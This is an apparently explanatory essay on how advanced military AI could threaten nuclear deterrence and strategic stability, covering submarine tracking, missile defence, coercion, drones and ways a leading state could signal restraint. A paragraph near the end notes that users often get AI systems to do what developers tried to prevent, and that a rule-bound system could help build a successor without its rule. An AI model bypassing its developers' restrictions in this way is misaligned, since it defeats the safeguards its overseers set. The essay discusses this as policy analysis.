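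Bombers are easier to find than hidden missiles. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine hit 41 Russian aircraft, including some used for nuclear command, and destroyed at least ten bombers, according to Ukrainian figures in Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*. The raid showed that cheap drones can destroy part of a nuclear force. But the aircraft were parked at known airfields, so the raid is weak evidence of how well AI could find a hidden missile.

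### Submarines

Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are quiet compared with ships and waves. Nuclear submarines have even collided because neither crew detected the other. An AI might find submarines more reliably by combining sonar with faint magnetic disturbances and satellite images of the wakes they leave on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, suggests adding satellites with lasers that could detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them once found.

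Each method of finding submarines has limits. Radar satellites can detect wakes only in certain conditions, and the drones would need far more endurance than most have now. A navy could also confuse the search by playing recordings of its submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites work by the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

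Press is less confident that submarines will stay hidden, because navies have misjudged this before. During parts of the Cold War, the United States was tracking every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often did not know how exposed its submarines were. Winter-Levy accepts that the US Navy was good at tracking them but says it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had silos and bombers. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, so the precedent may not apply to quieter ones, but it shows that a country's safest weapons can become vulnerable without the country knowing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan, a retired American general, warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

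### Missile defence after a first strike

A missile defence that intercepts 80 per cent of warheads would be nearly useless against a full attack, since 20 out of 100 would get through. It becomes far more useful after a first strike. If the strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 single-warhead missiles, on average five survive and one gets past the defence. The chance that none gets through is 37 per cent, the same as if the first strike had been 99 per cent effective with no missile defence. Russia and China therefore have reason to fear even an imperfect American defence. Press thinks better radars are making it more realistic to "mop up" survivors in this way.

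The Golden Dome programme, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, is the most ambitious attempt at such a defence in decades. Its most disputed part is a fleet of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines were still burning. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) modelled how many satellites different threats would require and found that a key factor is how long the target's engines burn.

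Suppose a satellite-based interceptor has two minutes to reach a missile and travels at six kilometres a second. It must start within 720 kilometres of the missile, and a circle with that radius covers about 1/313 of the Earth's surface. Satellites in low orbit can't hover over one place, so the United States would need about 313 of them, spread evenly, to have one in range on average. Stopping 100 missiles launched together from the same area would take about 31,000 satellites. If the enemy built faster-burning missiles that left only one minute, the number would rise to about 125,000. The satellites also fall out of orbit and need replacing. Stein and colleagues conclude that such a system would be expensive and brittle, and that enemies could easily get around it.

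GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reports that the Pentagon plans at least 300 to 500 satellites for missions including missile warning and tracking, but has no reliable estimate of what those tasks will cost. AI could help a missile defence predict a missile's path and distinguish real warheads from decoys. But it would need good data on enemy decoys, and rivals could manipulate their own missile tests to make that data misleading.

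Pimpale argues that AI could make missile defence affordable. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI did most of the engineering work and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender could afford to keep up. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s.

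Pimpale's figures do not fully support this. At two American rocket companies, research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made both free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of their present level. The rest pays for manufacturing, launches and parts. Some of this spending also goes on office work, and parts can be expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them, so costs could fall further. But a tenfold reduction would require AI to make factories much cheaper to run as well. The calculation also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, but the rival may be able to use cheap decoys.

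### Why a tracking system need not work

Geist and Lohn, who drew on three RAND workshops with nuclear and AI specialists, argue that a system for finding missiles "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". They add that a system that almost works could be more dangerous than one that fully works. If Chinese leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that the United States can secretly locate all their launchers, they will fear losing their whole force, even if the American system can't find any of them. That fear might also help the United States win concessions in a crisis without threatening to attack.

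Reassuring rivals is difficult because the most useful AI might be software that analyses pictures a state already collects, and rivals might not notice when it improved. But a state that was confident it could fool the AI would have less to fear from it, even if the AI was very good.

Differences in the size of nuclear forces make these fears harder to manage in East Asia. As Geist and Lohn point out, the United States wants to be able to find the launchers of a minor nuclear power such as North Korea, but Russia and China fear that the same technology could later threaten theirs. A 2019 collection on East Asian views of AI and nuclear risk, edited by Lora Saalman for SIPRI, deals with these problems of asymmetry and signalling. A state with few missiles may feel it has to move them early in a crisis, and a stronger rival could mistake this for preparation to attack. Saalman had earlier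 argued that Chinese strategists worry particularly about false negatives, in which a warning system misses a real attack. An American observer who thinks mainly about false alarms might see China's efforts to react faster as aggressive.

### What a frightened government can do

A government that doubts its ability to retaliate can protect its weapons in several ways, but most of them create new dangers.

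| Response | How it protects retaliation | How it adds to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | The attacker has more to destroy | Rivals may fear a first strike and build more themselves |
| Dispersing weapons | They are harder to find | Moving them can cause accidents or look like preparation for war |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before enemy warheads arrive | A false alarm could start a nuclear war |
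| Delegating authority to launch | Commanders can retaliate if their leaders are dead | More people could launch by mistake or without orders |

Adding more weapons of the same type helps if the attacker has to find each one separately, but does little against a breakthrough that would reveal them all. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival can find every mobile launcher, doubling their number leaves that chance at 20 per cent. If the state also has submarines, and there is a separate 20 per cent chance that the rival can find all of them, the chance that it can find both forces is 4 per cent. Press therefore recommends a mixture of mobile and hardened weapons, and thinks this could protect a deterrent without launch on warning or a large build-up. But a submarine fleet takes many years to build, while a government can almost immediately order its missile crews to react faster.

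In 1983 Soviet warning satellites falsely reported an American attack. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm a year, and its leaders have a one in 1,000 chance of mistaking it for a real attack. Over 30 years, the chance of an accidental launch is about 3 per cent. If shorter decision times raised the chance of a mistake to one in 100, that risk would rise to 26 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how small changes in procedure could matter more than a rival's ability to attack. Geist and Lohn suggest that AI could make warning systems more reliable. However, an enemy that thought it could trick the AI might become more willing to strike.

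Some states have already planned for the death of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. According to Geist and Lohn, it would pass launch authority to officers in the field but always require a human decision, and Soviet leaders rejected a fully automatic version. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives two technical reasons for not handing the decision to AI today: enemies could manipulate its inputs, and there are no past nuclear wars for it to learn from.

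### Whether AI has already caused a build-up

The Pentagon estimated that China's nuclear arsenal grew from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024. In a policy paper in late 2025, the Chinese government did not openly acknowledge or explain this growth. But according to the Arms Control Association, it accused the United States of deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and attack. It also said China was improving its early warning, its ability to react quickly and its missiles' ability to penetrate defences. The Pentagon says China is making progress towards being able to launch a counterstrike on warning of an attack.

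American missile defence is therefore a plausible cause of China's build-up, but probably not the only one. Golden Dome can't have started it, because researchers found about 300 new Chinese missile silos in satellite images in 2021, four years before Trump ordered the programme. The older American system had only 44 long-range interceptors, though these would have mattered more after an American first strike. Press notes that China gave up its small, vulnerable force as it became more powerful and more active abroad, which suggests ambition played a part too. There is no good public evidence that fear of AI drove the expansion.

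The case that AI has influenced Russia is a little stronger. Geist and Lohn say that AI progress contributed to Russia's decision to build the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile that carries several warheads and would probably have to launch before an attack arrived. They infer this from Russian military debates about whether mobile missiles could still survive. But President Putin presented the Sarmat and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, as responses to American missile defence, which a treaty had limited until the United States withdrew from it in 2002. AI may have added to Russia's older fear of losing its ability to retaliate, and it also helps Poseidon steer itself across an ocean.

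China's expansion has in turn led to calls for more American weapons, though neither the expansion nor the calls required AI. In June 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2025) argued that the United States probably could not threaten all the new Chinese targets and should consider loading more warheads onto its existing missiles.

### Why the sceptics expect deterrence to survive

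In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike are mainly practical. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work correctly at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse the attack against the real target. An AI could run simulations, but its makers would have to guess at many of the enemy's procedures. Fearon doubts that even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

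The defender also has many ways to make the attack harder, often with simple technology. It can build decoys, move launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon mentions a suggestion that missile submarines could patrol Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies could not reach them. Even near-perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling one into a city or sending it by underwater drone.

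Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion about cyberattacks on nuclear command, which they think would be more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. Such an attack could in principle disable every type of weapon at once, but the American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Attackers also could not test their software on the real network without risking discovery, and the other side might take the intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack.

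A political leader would still have to trust even an apparently perfect system. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, and would then risk American cities by acting on it. The harm from a single mistake could far outweigh anything the United States hoped to gain.

Some strategists think an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons can be useful even if some of the weapons survive. American policy has long included damage limitation, which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible to reduce the harm they could do. A government that expected to lose two cities rather than 20 might take more risks in a crisis. Many academics reply that even a few nuclear explosions would be such a disaster that the difference should not affect policy. AI could still change how some governments behave well before it made a fully disarming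 strike possible.

The sceptics make a strong case that AI will not soon abolish nuclear deterrence, but their case is less reassuring about stability. Winter-Levy says that the countermeasures are a form of arms race and could make accidents more likely. Some of Fearon's examples would themselves be frightening. If American police found a foreign nuclear device hidden in a port, the discovery could start the war that the device was meant to deter. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he accepts that each side's fear of the other could be dangerous in an intense crisis.

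Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument also depends on defenders having time to respond. If AI took only weeks to improve a state's ability to find missiles, a rival that needed years to build new submarines could be exposed in the meantime. They take this possibility seriously, though they expect armed forces to need much longer than a few weeks to test a new system and trust it. The danger would be greatest for states with small arsenals and few types of weapon, because a single breakthrough could threaten all their weapons.

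## What a state far ahead could do, and how weaker states could respond

A state with a large lead in AI weapons could benefit from it without fighting. If AI raised its chance of winning a war over 100 dollars to 90 per cent and cut its losses from fighting to 5 dollars, it would expect to gain 85 dollars from war, so it could demand at least that much in peacetime. A rival that would lose 20 dollars by fighting, for a 10 per cent chance of winning the 100 dollars, would do better to hand over the whole sum.

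### Getting its way without a war

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrent threats, which are meant to stop another state from doing something, from compellent threats, which are meant to make it do something, such as withdraw its troops. A strong state may need neither if its neighbours adjust their behaviour in advance. Finland stayed independent after the Second World War, but it turned down American aid under the Marshall Plan in 1947 and kept out of Western alliances, largely to avoid provoking the Soviet Union. Researchers who count threats and crises will miss concessions like these.

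Power also makes some threats less effective, because the weaker state has to believe that giving in will end the demands. Suppose it has 50 dollars, fighting is worth 15 to it, and its rival demands 20. If the rival will then be satisfied, the weaker state keeps 30 dollars and should give in. But if the concession weakens its defences, the rival might make a second demand that leaves it with only 5. The weaker state should fight now if it thinks the chance of a second demand is above 60 per cent.

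Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested this idea in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* by asking Americans how they would respond to demands from China in an imaginary dispute. When the scenario made China more powerful, people found its threats more credible but its promises of restraint less so. A history of restraint made the promises more credible. Ordinary citizens may not react as governments do, but the same problem has arisen in real disputes. Saddam Hussein had little reason to comply with American demands in 2002 if he expected Washington to overthrow him anyway. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after seeking assurances that the United States would not try to remove him, but in 2011 American and allied aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

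A weak state may also refuse a demand because it doesn't want to look like an easy target. In theory, a strong state could overcome this by asking for less or offering something in return. But Sechser argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that military strength makes it harder for the strong state to judge how much it needs to offer.

### When machines do the fighting

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think leaders will face less political opposition to war as machines replace soldiers. They therefore expect more wars, even on the optimistic assumption that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than human forces do.

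AI weapons would probably lead to more small clashes between equally matched states. A government might send a drone into disputed airspace where it would not risk a pilot, and its rival might be more willing to shoot down a drone than a piloted aircraft. Each incident could be minor, but a series of them might eventually kill someone or convince one side that a larger attack was coming.

An incident in June 2019 supports only the first part of this argument, and the two countries were far from equal. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and an Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft nearby. President Trump then called off an air strike, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Iran seems to have been readier to shoot because the drone had no pilot, but this also made it easier for the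 United States not to escalate.

When a state attacks a much weaker one, its main political risk is often the death of its own soldiers. The United States pulled its forces out of Somalia within six months of losing 18 soldiers in one battle in Mogadishu in 1993. Losing 18 robots would have created far less pressure to leave. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also point out that if machines did the fighting, fewer people would be on the battlefield to witness it. War crimes would be easier to hide, and leaders might hear less about weapons that performed badly and so overestimate what those weapons could do in the next war.

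Machines could therefore save lives in each war and still increase the total number of deaths. If a typical war kills 1,000 of the attacker's soldiers and 5,000 other people, replacing all the attacker's soldiers with machines cuts the deaths from 6,000 to 5,000. A 20 per cent increase in the number of wars would cancel that benefit.

### How much drones change public opinion

*The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) tested whether removing the risk to soldiers makes people more willing to support war. More than 3,000 Americans, recruited online, each read a made-up news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. Its purpose was to fight terrorists, stop mass killings, punish a foreign state for threatening oil shipments or protect a government from its internal enemies. About 300 people read each of the 12 versions.

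Readers expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They were also more willing to support drone strikes than a ground attack, whatever the purpose. Drones were more popular than piloted aircraft too, except for stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. Support differed between drones and ground troops by about as much as it did between men and women. Support also depended on the purpose of the attack, and was highest for fighting terrorists.

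Walsh and Schulzke conclude that using drones could shift opinion in favour of a war when the public is almost evenly divided, but would not make an unpopular war popular. Even this may overstate the effect of drones, because participants in the experiment might have taken their use as a clue about the conflict, for example that it was too dangerous for ground troops. When other researchers repeated the experiment and told people that the weather had determined the choice of weapon, support for drones and ground troops was about the same.

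These findings are evidence against a large effect from the drones of 2015, but they don't settle the argument about autonomous weapons. The participants judged a planned attack, but casualties may matter more after years of war. Drones also could not occupy a city, so a government that wanted to occupy one still had to risk its soldiers. Robots that could take and hold territory would remove that risk from a much wider range of wars. Surveys of Americans are also a poor guide to countries whose rulers can ignore public opinion.

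### Does cheap force make threats less convincing?

If one side can fight a war with little sacrifice, its threats might become less persuasive. In her book *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that a state shows it is serious by accepting sacrifices. An opponent may therefore think that a government which threatens only drone strikes will give up if they fail. She found that American threats meant to make an opponent change its behaviour succeeded 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards, when the United States could fight with less sacrifice.

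Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, doubts this evidence, which consists of 11 threats in the first period and eight in the second. He questions three of the Cold War successes. If they are not counted as successes, the earlier success rate falls to 27 per cent and the difference between the periods almost disappears.

Sechser thinks American threats fail because war is still too expensive. Bombing Libya in 2011 cost the United States little, but occupying it would have cost a great deal. President Obama announced that he would not send ground troops, so Gaddafi could hope to outlast the bombing. On this view, better drones alone would not greatly strengthen a state's threats, but robots that made a long occupation affordable might.

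### Does one dominant power keep the peace?

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no military equal. *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argued that this imbalance would keep the peace. No other state could hope to defeat the United States in a struggle for world leadership, so the most dangerous kind of rivalry would disappear. Other major powers would do better to side with Washington than to oppose it, and Washington could settle many of their quarrels.

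Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), agrees that a world with only one great power cannot have a war between great powers. But he expects that power to fight weaker states. These states cannot be sure what it intends, and no other great power can protect them, so some will try to get nuclear weapons. The dominant state then has a reason to attack before they succeed. Others may misjudge what it will tolerate, as Iraq did when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. After Iraq lost the war that followed, its minister Tariq Aziz complained that "we don't have a patron anymore."

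Monteiro supports his argument by comparing how often great powers have been at war. The table counts each great power separately, so a calendar year with two great powers counts as two great-power years.

| Period | Great powers | Great-power years | Years at war | Share at war | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Eight at various times | 791 | 143 | 18% | 33 |
| 1946–1989 | United States and Soviet Union | 88 | 14 | 16% | 3 |
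| 1990–2011 | United States | 22 | 13 | 59% | 4 |

The last row covers one country and four wars, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Afghanistan and Iraq account for 11 of the 13 years of war, and without them the share would be 9 per cent, lower than in either earlier period. The counting method also makes the Cold War look more peaceful, because a superpower at peace offsets one at war. At least one superpower was fighting in up to 14 of the 44 calendar years, or 32 per cent. Monteiro says the period since 1990 is too short to test his theory.

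Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, replied that the figures were a convoluted way of describing the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He considered the years since 1990 the most peaceful on record by most other measures, including the number of wars and a person's chance of dying in one, but he was writing a decade before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He also noted that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan soon became campaigns against insurgents, which a theory about relations between states does not obviously explain.

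Both theories could be right, because Wohlforth was mainly concerned with the strongest states and Monteiro with the weaker ones. The American attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 fit Monteiro's account well, since Iran had a nuclear programme and no great power was willing to fight on its side.

A large lead in AI could put more states in Iran's position. Monteiro thinks countries able to deter the dominant state, including China, Russia and North Korea, are fairly safe. If AI made their nuclear weapons unreliable, they would lose much of that safety. Neither theory is based on experience of a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States has never been able to control what every other state does.

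### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. It dropped two on Japan, which surrendered within a week of the second. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, count this as a plausible success for a nuclear threat. They think surprise made the threat more effective, because Japan had not known about the bomb when it decided to go to war. But the Soviet Union also declared war on Japan in the week of the bombings, and historians disagree about which mattered more.

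After that, the monopoly brought the United States few visible gains. Communists backed by Moscow took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union cut off road and rail access to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain to hint at an atomic attack, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. It supplied West Berlin by air until the Soviet Union ended the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb may have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting at the transport planes, but we cannot be sure.

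The United States did not gain overwhelming power from its nuclear monopoly. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army was much stronger than the Western forces in Europe. Monteiro therefore does not count the United States as the only great power in those years. In August 1945, Stalin responded to the threat of falling behind by ordering a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and he had one four years later.

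These years show that a state can be far ahead in one extraordinary weapon and still be unable to dictate to a large rival. They are weaker evidence about advanced AI, because it might also improve conventional forces. American leaders could not have driven the Soviet army out of eastern Europe with a few dozen bombs, but they might have demanded more if they had also had a far stronger army.

### Do nuclear-armed states win more disputes?

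*Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) examines 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. Some involved several states, making 242 pairs of challenger and target. A threat counted as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. The book's lists include no American compellent threats from 1945 to 1949, but they leave out demands made during wars, such as the one to Japan.

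Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded in ten of 49 cases, or 20 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for other challengers. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in all other cases. After Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for other factors, such as conventional strength and the stakes, they found no reliable difference in success rates between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers.

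Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to what coercion usually requires. A nuclear bomb cannot free hostages or capture a city intact, and using one over a limited dispute would turn much of the world against the attacker. In 1982, Argentina ignored Britain's demand to leave the Falkland Islands, although only Britain had nuclear weapons. British troops and ships had to retake the islands.

Success rates are an imperfect measure of power, however, because stronger states may ask for more. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives an example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of what is in dispute and weak states demand 30 per cent. If both get their way half the time, the strong states still gain three times as much. Some targets may also have given in before anyone threatened them. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to allow for this with a model of when states make threats,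 and their main result did not change.

Matthew Kroenig, using a different set of crises, found that states with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents were more likely to win. He discussed the apparent conflict in another Duck of Minerva post. But his data include crises in which nobody made a compellent threat. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* raises the further problem that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons. Such states may do better or worse in disputes for reasons unrelated to the bomb.

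Few of these disputes involved nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser found only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, three of which succeeded. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the small number shows that nuclear states seldom make such threats.

AI weapons might be more useful for coercion than nuclear weapons because a government could use them on a small scale. It could disable one port with a cyberattack or sink one ship with drones, and then threaten to continue. The poor record of nuclear coercion is a reason to doubt that destructive power alone wins concessions, but weapons that leaders would be more willing to use could still be dangerous.

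### How weaker states could respond

Most weak states would probably accommodate a dominant one, as Monteiro expects. They would avoid a war they could not win, but would lose some control over their foreign policy. Those that resisted would need allies, a way to inflict heavy losses on an attacker, or a weapon the stronger state still feared.

The value of an alliance depends on whether its members fight together. Suppose a state has 100 aircraft, each nine times as lethal as those of its three neighbours, who have 100 each. Under Lanchester's square law, the neighbours' combined force of 300 would match it. If it could fight them one at a time, it would defeat all three and still have about 82 aircraft. Real air battles don't follow the law closely, but a dominant state would have a similar reason to divide its opponents. A friendly major power may also be unwilling to risk helping the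 weaker states. Serbia hoped for Russian help against NATO in 1999, but Russia eventually pressed it to accept NATO's terms.

Cheap drones can increase an invader's losses, and they are spreading quickly. They may deter an invader less if it also uses machines. A defender that destroys 1,000 robots worth $50,000 each has cost its enemy $50 million, which a rich country can easily afford. If it had killed 1,000 soldiers instead, the invading government might have faced protests and lost an election.

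Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore expect weaker states to look for human targets away from the battlefield. They warn of terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians, since a state that cannot kill enemy soldiers in battle may see no other way to make its enemy suffer. Such attacks could easily backfire, because Walsh and Schulzke's participants were most willing to support force against terrorists. An attack on an enemy's cities might therefore increase support for a war among the enemy's public.

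Nuclear weapons are the most reliable protection for a state that can get them. Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly doubt that nuclear threats work for coercion, and they accept that such threats can be convincing when a country is defending its own survival. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006 and has not been invaded. Leaders elsewhere can compare its experience with those of Libya, which gave up its programme, and Iran, which never built a bomb. A large American or Chinese lead in AI could therefore encourage other countries to seek nuclear weapons. But trying to build them might provoke the attack those countries fear, and an AI system that was good at finding secret laboratories would make the attempt more dangerous.

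### Dependence on AI as a weakness

A leading state's AI could also give weaker states something to attack. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox. Simmons-Edler and colleagues summarise it as the idea that military dominance may not bring stability if it depends on a technology that needs a scarce or controlled resource. They list skilled researchers, useful data and chip factories as such resources for AI weapons.

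Suppose a state's army has a strength of 70 and would still have 60 if its computer networks failed. Its rival has a strength of 50 and cannot win either way. The state then reorganises its forces around AI, which raises their strength to 100 but leaves them with only 30 if the networks fail. The rival is now further behind in an ordinary battle, but could win if it disabled the networks first. In a crisis, the rival would have a strong reason to attack the networks early. The leading state would know this and might strike first.

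Greater autonomy would remove some of these weaknesses but could add others. A drone that needs no radio link is harder to jam, but thousands of drones running the same software may all have the same flaw. A state can reduce the danger by keeping spare networks, using several kinds of software and training its forces to fight without AI. These precautions cost money and may reduce the advantage AI provides.

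A weak state could exploit the paradox without matching its enemy's AI, just as a country without an air force can still attack an airfield. But it would have to find and reach the right targets. A cyberattack might fail, and an attack on data centres or chip plants could provoke a devastating response.

### The view from states without AI industries

Countries that do not expect to lead in military AI can also ask for limits that apply to every country. By 2020 at least 30 countries had called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. Most were in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Pakistan, which in 2013 became the first country to call for a ban, has argued at the UN that such weapons would lower the threshold for war because the states using them would not risk their own soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make essentially the same argument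 about unequal opponents.

These governments have an interest in a ban because they would give up little and it would restrain stronger states. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but it helps explain why the leading military powers have been less enthusiastic. Many developing countries have also insisted that new rules must not stop them from obtaining civilian AI. Much of the same technology can guide a weapon, so a treaty that protected this access would do little to keep the weapons from spreading.

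## Reassurance and agreements that limit development

A state that leads in AI weapons has its own reasons to want limits. If rivals expect it to use its lead against them, they may attack early, sabotage its data centres or build more nuclear weapons. The leading state can try to reassure them on its own, or negotiate an agreement that limits what both sides build.

### Promising not to use a lead

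In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if advanced AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They define "trampling" as using such an advantage to destroy another country's independence. The United States would have to convince its rivals before it gained the advantage, while they could still attack.

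Other states would have two reasons to doubt an American promise of restraint, even if breaking it carried a penalty. AI might make the United States so rich and powerful that a penalty that looks severe today would no longer matter to it, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. American intentions might also change, which they call the type-shift problem. A president who sincerely promised restraint would eventually leave office, and even the same president might become more ambitious once domination looked easy.

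In Patell and Guest's model, the leading state is either aggressive or restrained, and its rival can't tell which. A restrained leader has nothing to gain from trampling the rival. The leader first gives some costly sign of restraint, and the rival decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to trample the rival. Suppose a war would cost each side $20, while trampling would cost the rival $80 and be worth $100 to an aggressive leader. The rival does better to attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 25 per cent (20 divided by 80).

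### Four kinds of costly signal

A government ties its hands if it arranges to suffer a penalty for breaking its promise. The United States could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, and Congress could pass a law requiring the president to consult it before a first strike. Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, so a short attack by machines might have escaped it. A more serious problem is that American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the United States gains from it. Other countries could do little to punish a state that already had a decisive advantage.

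A government pays a sunk cost immediately and an instalment cost later, and it pays both regardless of what else it does. The United States could incur both by funding research every year on making AI systems follow written rules that include respect for sovereignty. But AI companies already want systems that follow rules, so this spending would be weak evidence of American intentions.

Even spending money solely to signal restraint has the same weakness. In the example, a restrained leader would pay up to 20 dollars to avoid a war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and could then dominate its rival. An aggressive leader would therefore match any payment a restrained leader would make.

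A reducible cost is one that a government pays in advance but recovers if it keeps its promise. For example, Patell and Guest suggest putting many American AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could destroy them if the United States overrode a rival's interests.

The table shows how an aggressive leader would fare overall after giving a signal that cost 110 dollars.

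| Kind of cost | If it keeps its promise | If it tramples its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | $0 | −$10 |
| Sunk | −$110 | −$10 |
| Instalment | −$110 | −$10 |
| Reducible, fully recovered | $0 | −$10 |

A sunk or instalment cost doesn't deter the leader from attacking, because the leader pays it either way and can win back 100 dollars by attacking. Tying hands (accepting a penalty for attacking) and reducible costs (which shrink if the leader doesn't attack) do deter it, but only if they are large enough. If advanced AI raised the value of attacking to 1,000 dollars, a penalty of 110 dollars would make little difference.

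The United States could add to the chips held in the host country as its own economy grew. Patell and Guest also mention handing over historical treasures, which AI would not make more plentiful. But a state with a decisive advantage might take its property back. If the host were ready to destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which would be harder. The United States would also have to leave a large part of its AI industry at the mercy of a foreign government, and Patell and Guest accept that this is far outside current policy.

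### Weapons that cannot strike first

Instead of making an attack expensive, the leading state could try to make itself unable to attack. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. One example is the "active shield", which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987. It is a weapon with built-in constraints on offensive use, such as a missile that can fire only after an enemy has attacked.

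Rivals would need to check that the constraint was real, that the state could not remove it and that the state was not secretly building ordinary weapons as well. Active shields would also have to make up most of the state's arsenal. The hardest part may be deciding when the weapon should unlock. Its owner could fake an enemy attack to use it, while an enemy could hide a real attack to keep it locked. A simpler constraint would disable a weapon that left a certain area, since a machine can work out where it is more easily than who started a war. The United States already puts electronic locks on nuclear weapons, but these stop unauthorised people from using them and don't restrain the government itself.

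The United States could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help dominate another country. But users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. A system that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries useful for weapons, or help build a successor without the same rule. Engineers might try to make each system pass the rule on to the next, but the rule would then be hard to correct if it proved mistaken.

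### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be difficult to demonstrate to a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, though several policies combined with technical breakthroughs might be enough. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure. For example, a rival might think there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then gain it and a 50 per cent chance that it would use it. The overall risk would be 12.5 per cent, below the 25 per cent at which the rival would attack. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years would also need reassurance only until then.

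In this example the rival would not have attacked anyway. If faster AI progress made it certain that the United States would get the advantage, the risk would rise to 50 per cent, and American promises would have to halve it to prevent an attack. Reassurance is therefore easiest while the risk is still too low to provoke an attack, which is a reason to start early.

Restraint in this sense also assures a country only of its survival. China could be certain that the United States would never destroy it and still expect to face harsher demands over Taiwan or trade. In Powell's model, that expectation is enough to cause a war. Restraint therefore leaves much of the commitment problem unsolved, and Patell and Guest claim only that it deserves comparison with other strategies.

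### When reassurance looks like a threat

A rival may also misread a sincere signal. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a crisis simulation he helped to organise in the 2010s. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting this to reassure the Chinese team. The move alarmed Chinese participants, who thought the carrier was now ideally placed to launch attacks and less exposed to attack itself.

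This was a single exercise unrelated to AI, but states could easily make the same mistake with AI weapons. Patell and Guest suggest stricter congressional oversight of secret AI-derived weapons, but warn that announcing it could make rivals think such weapons were close. Moving chips abroad could also look like an attempt to protect them from a coming war.

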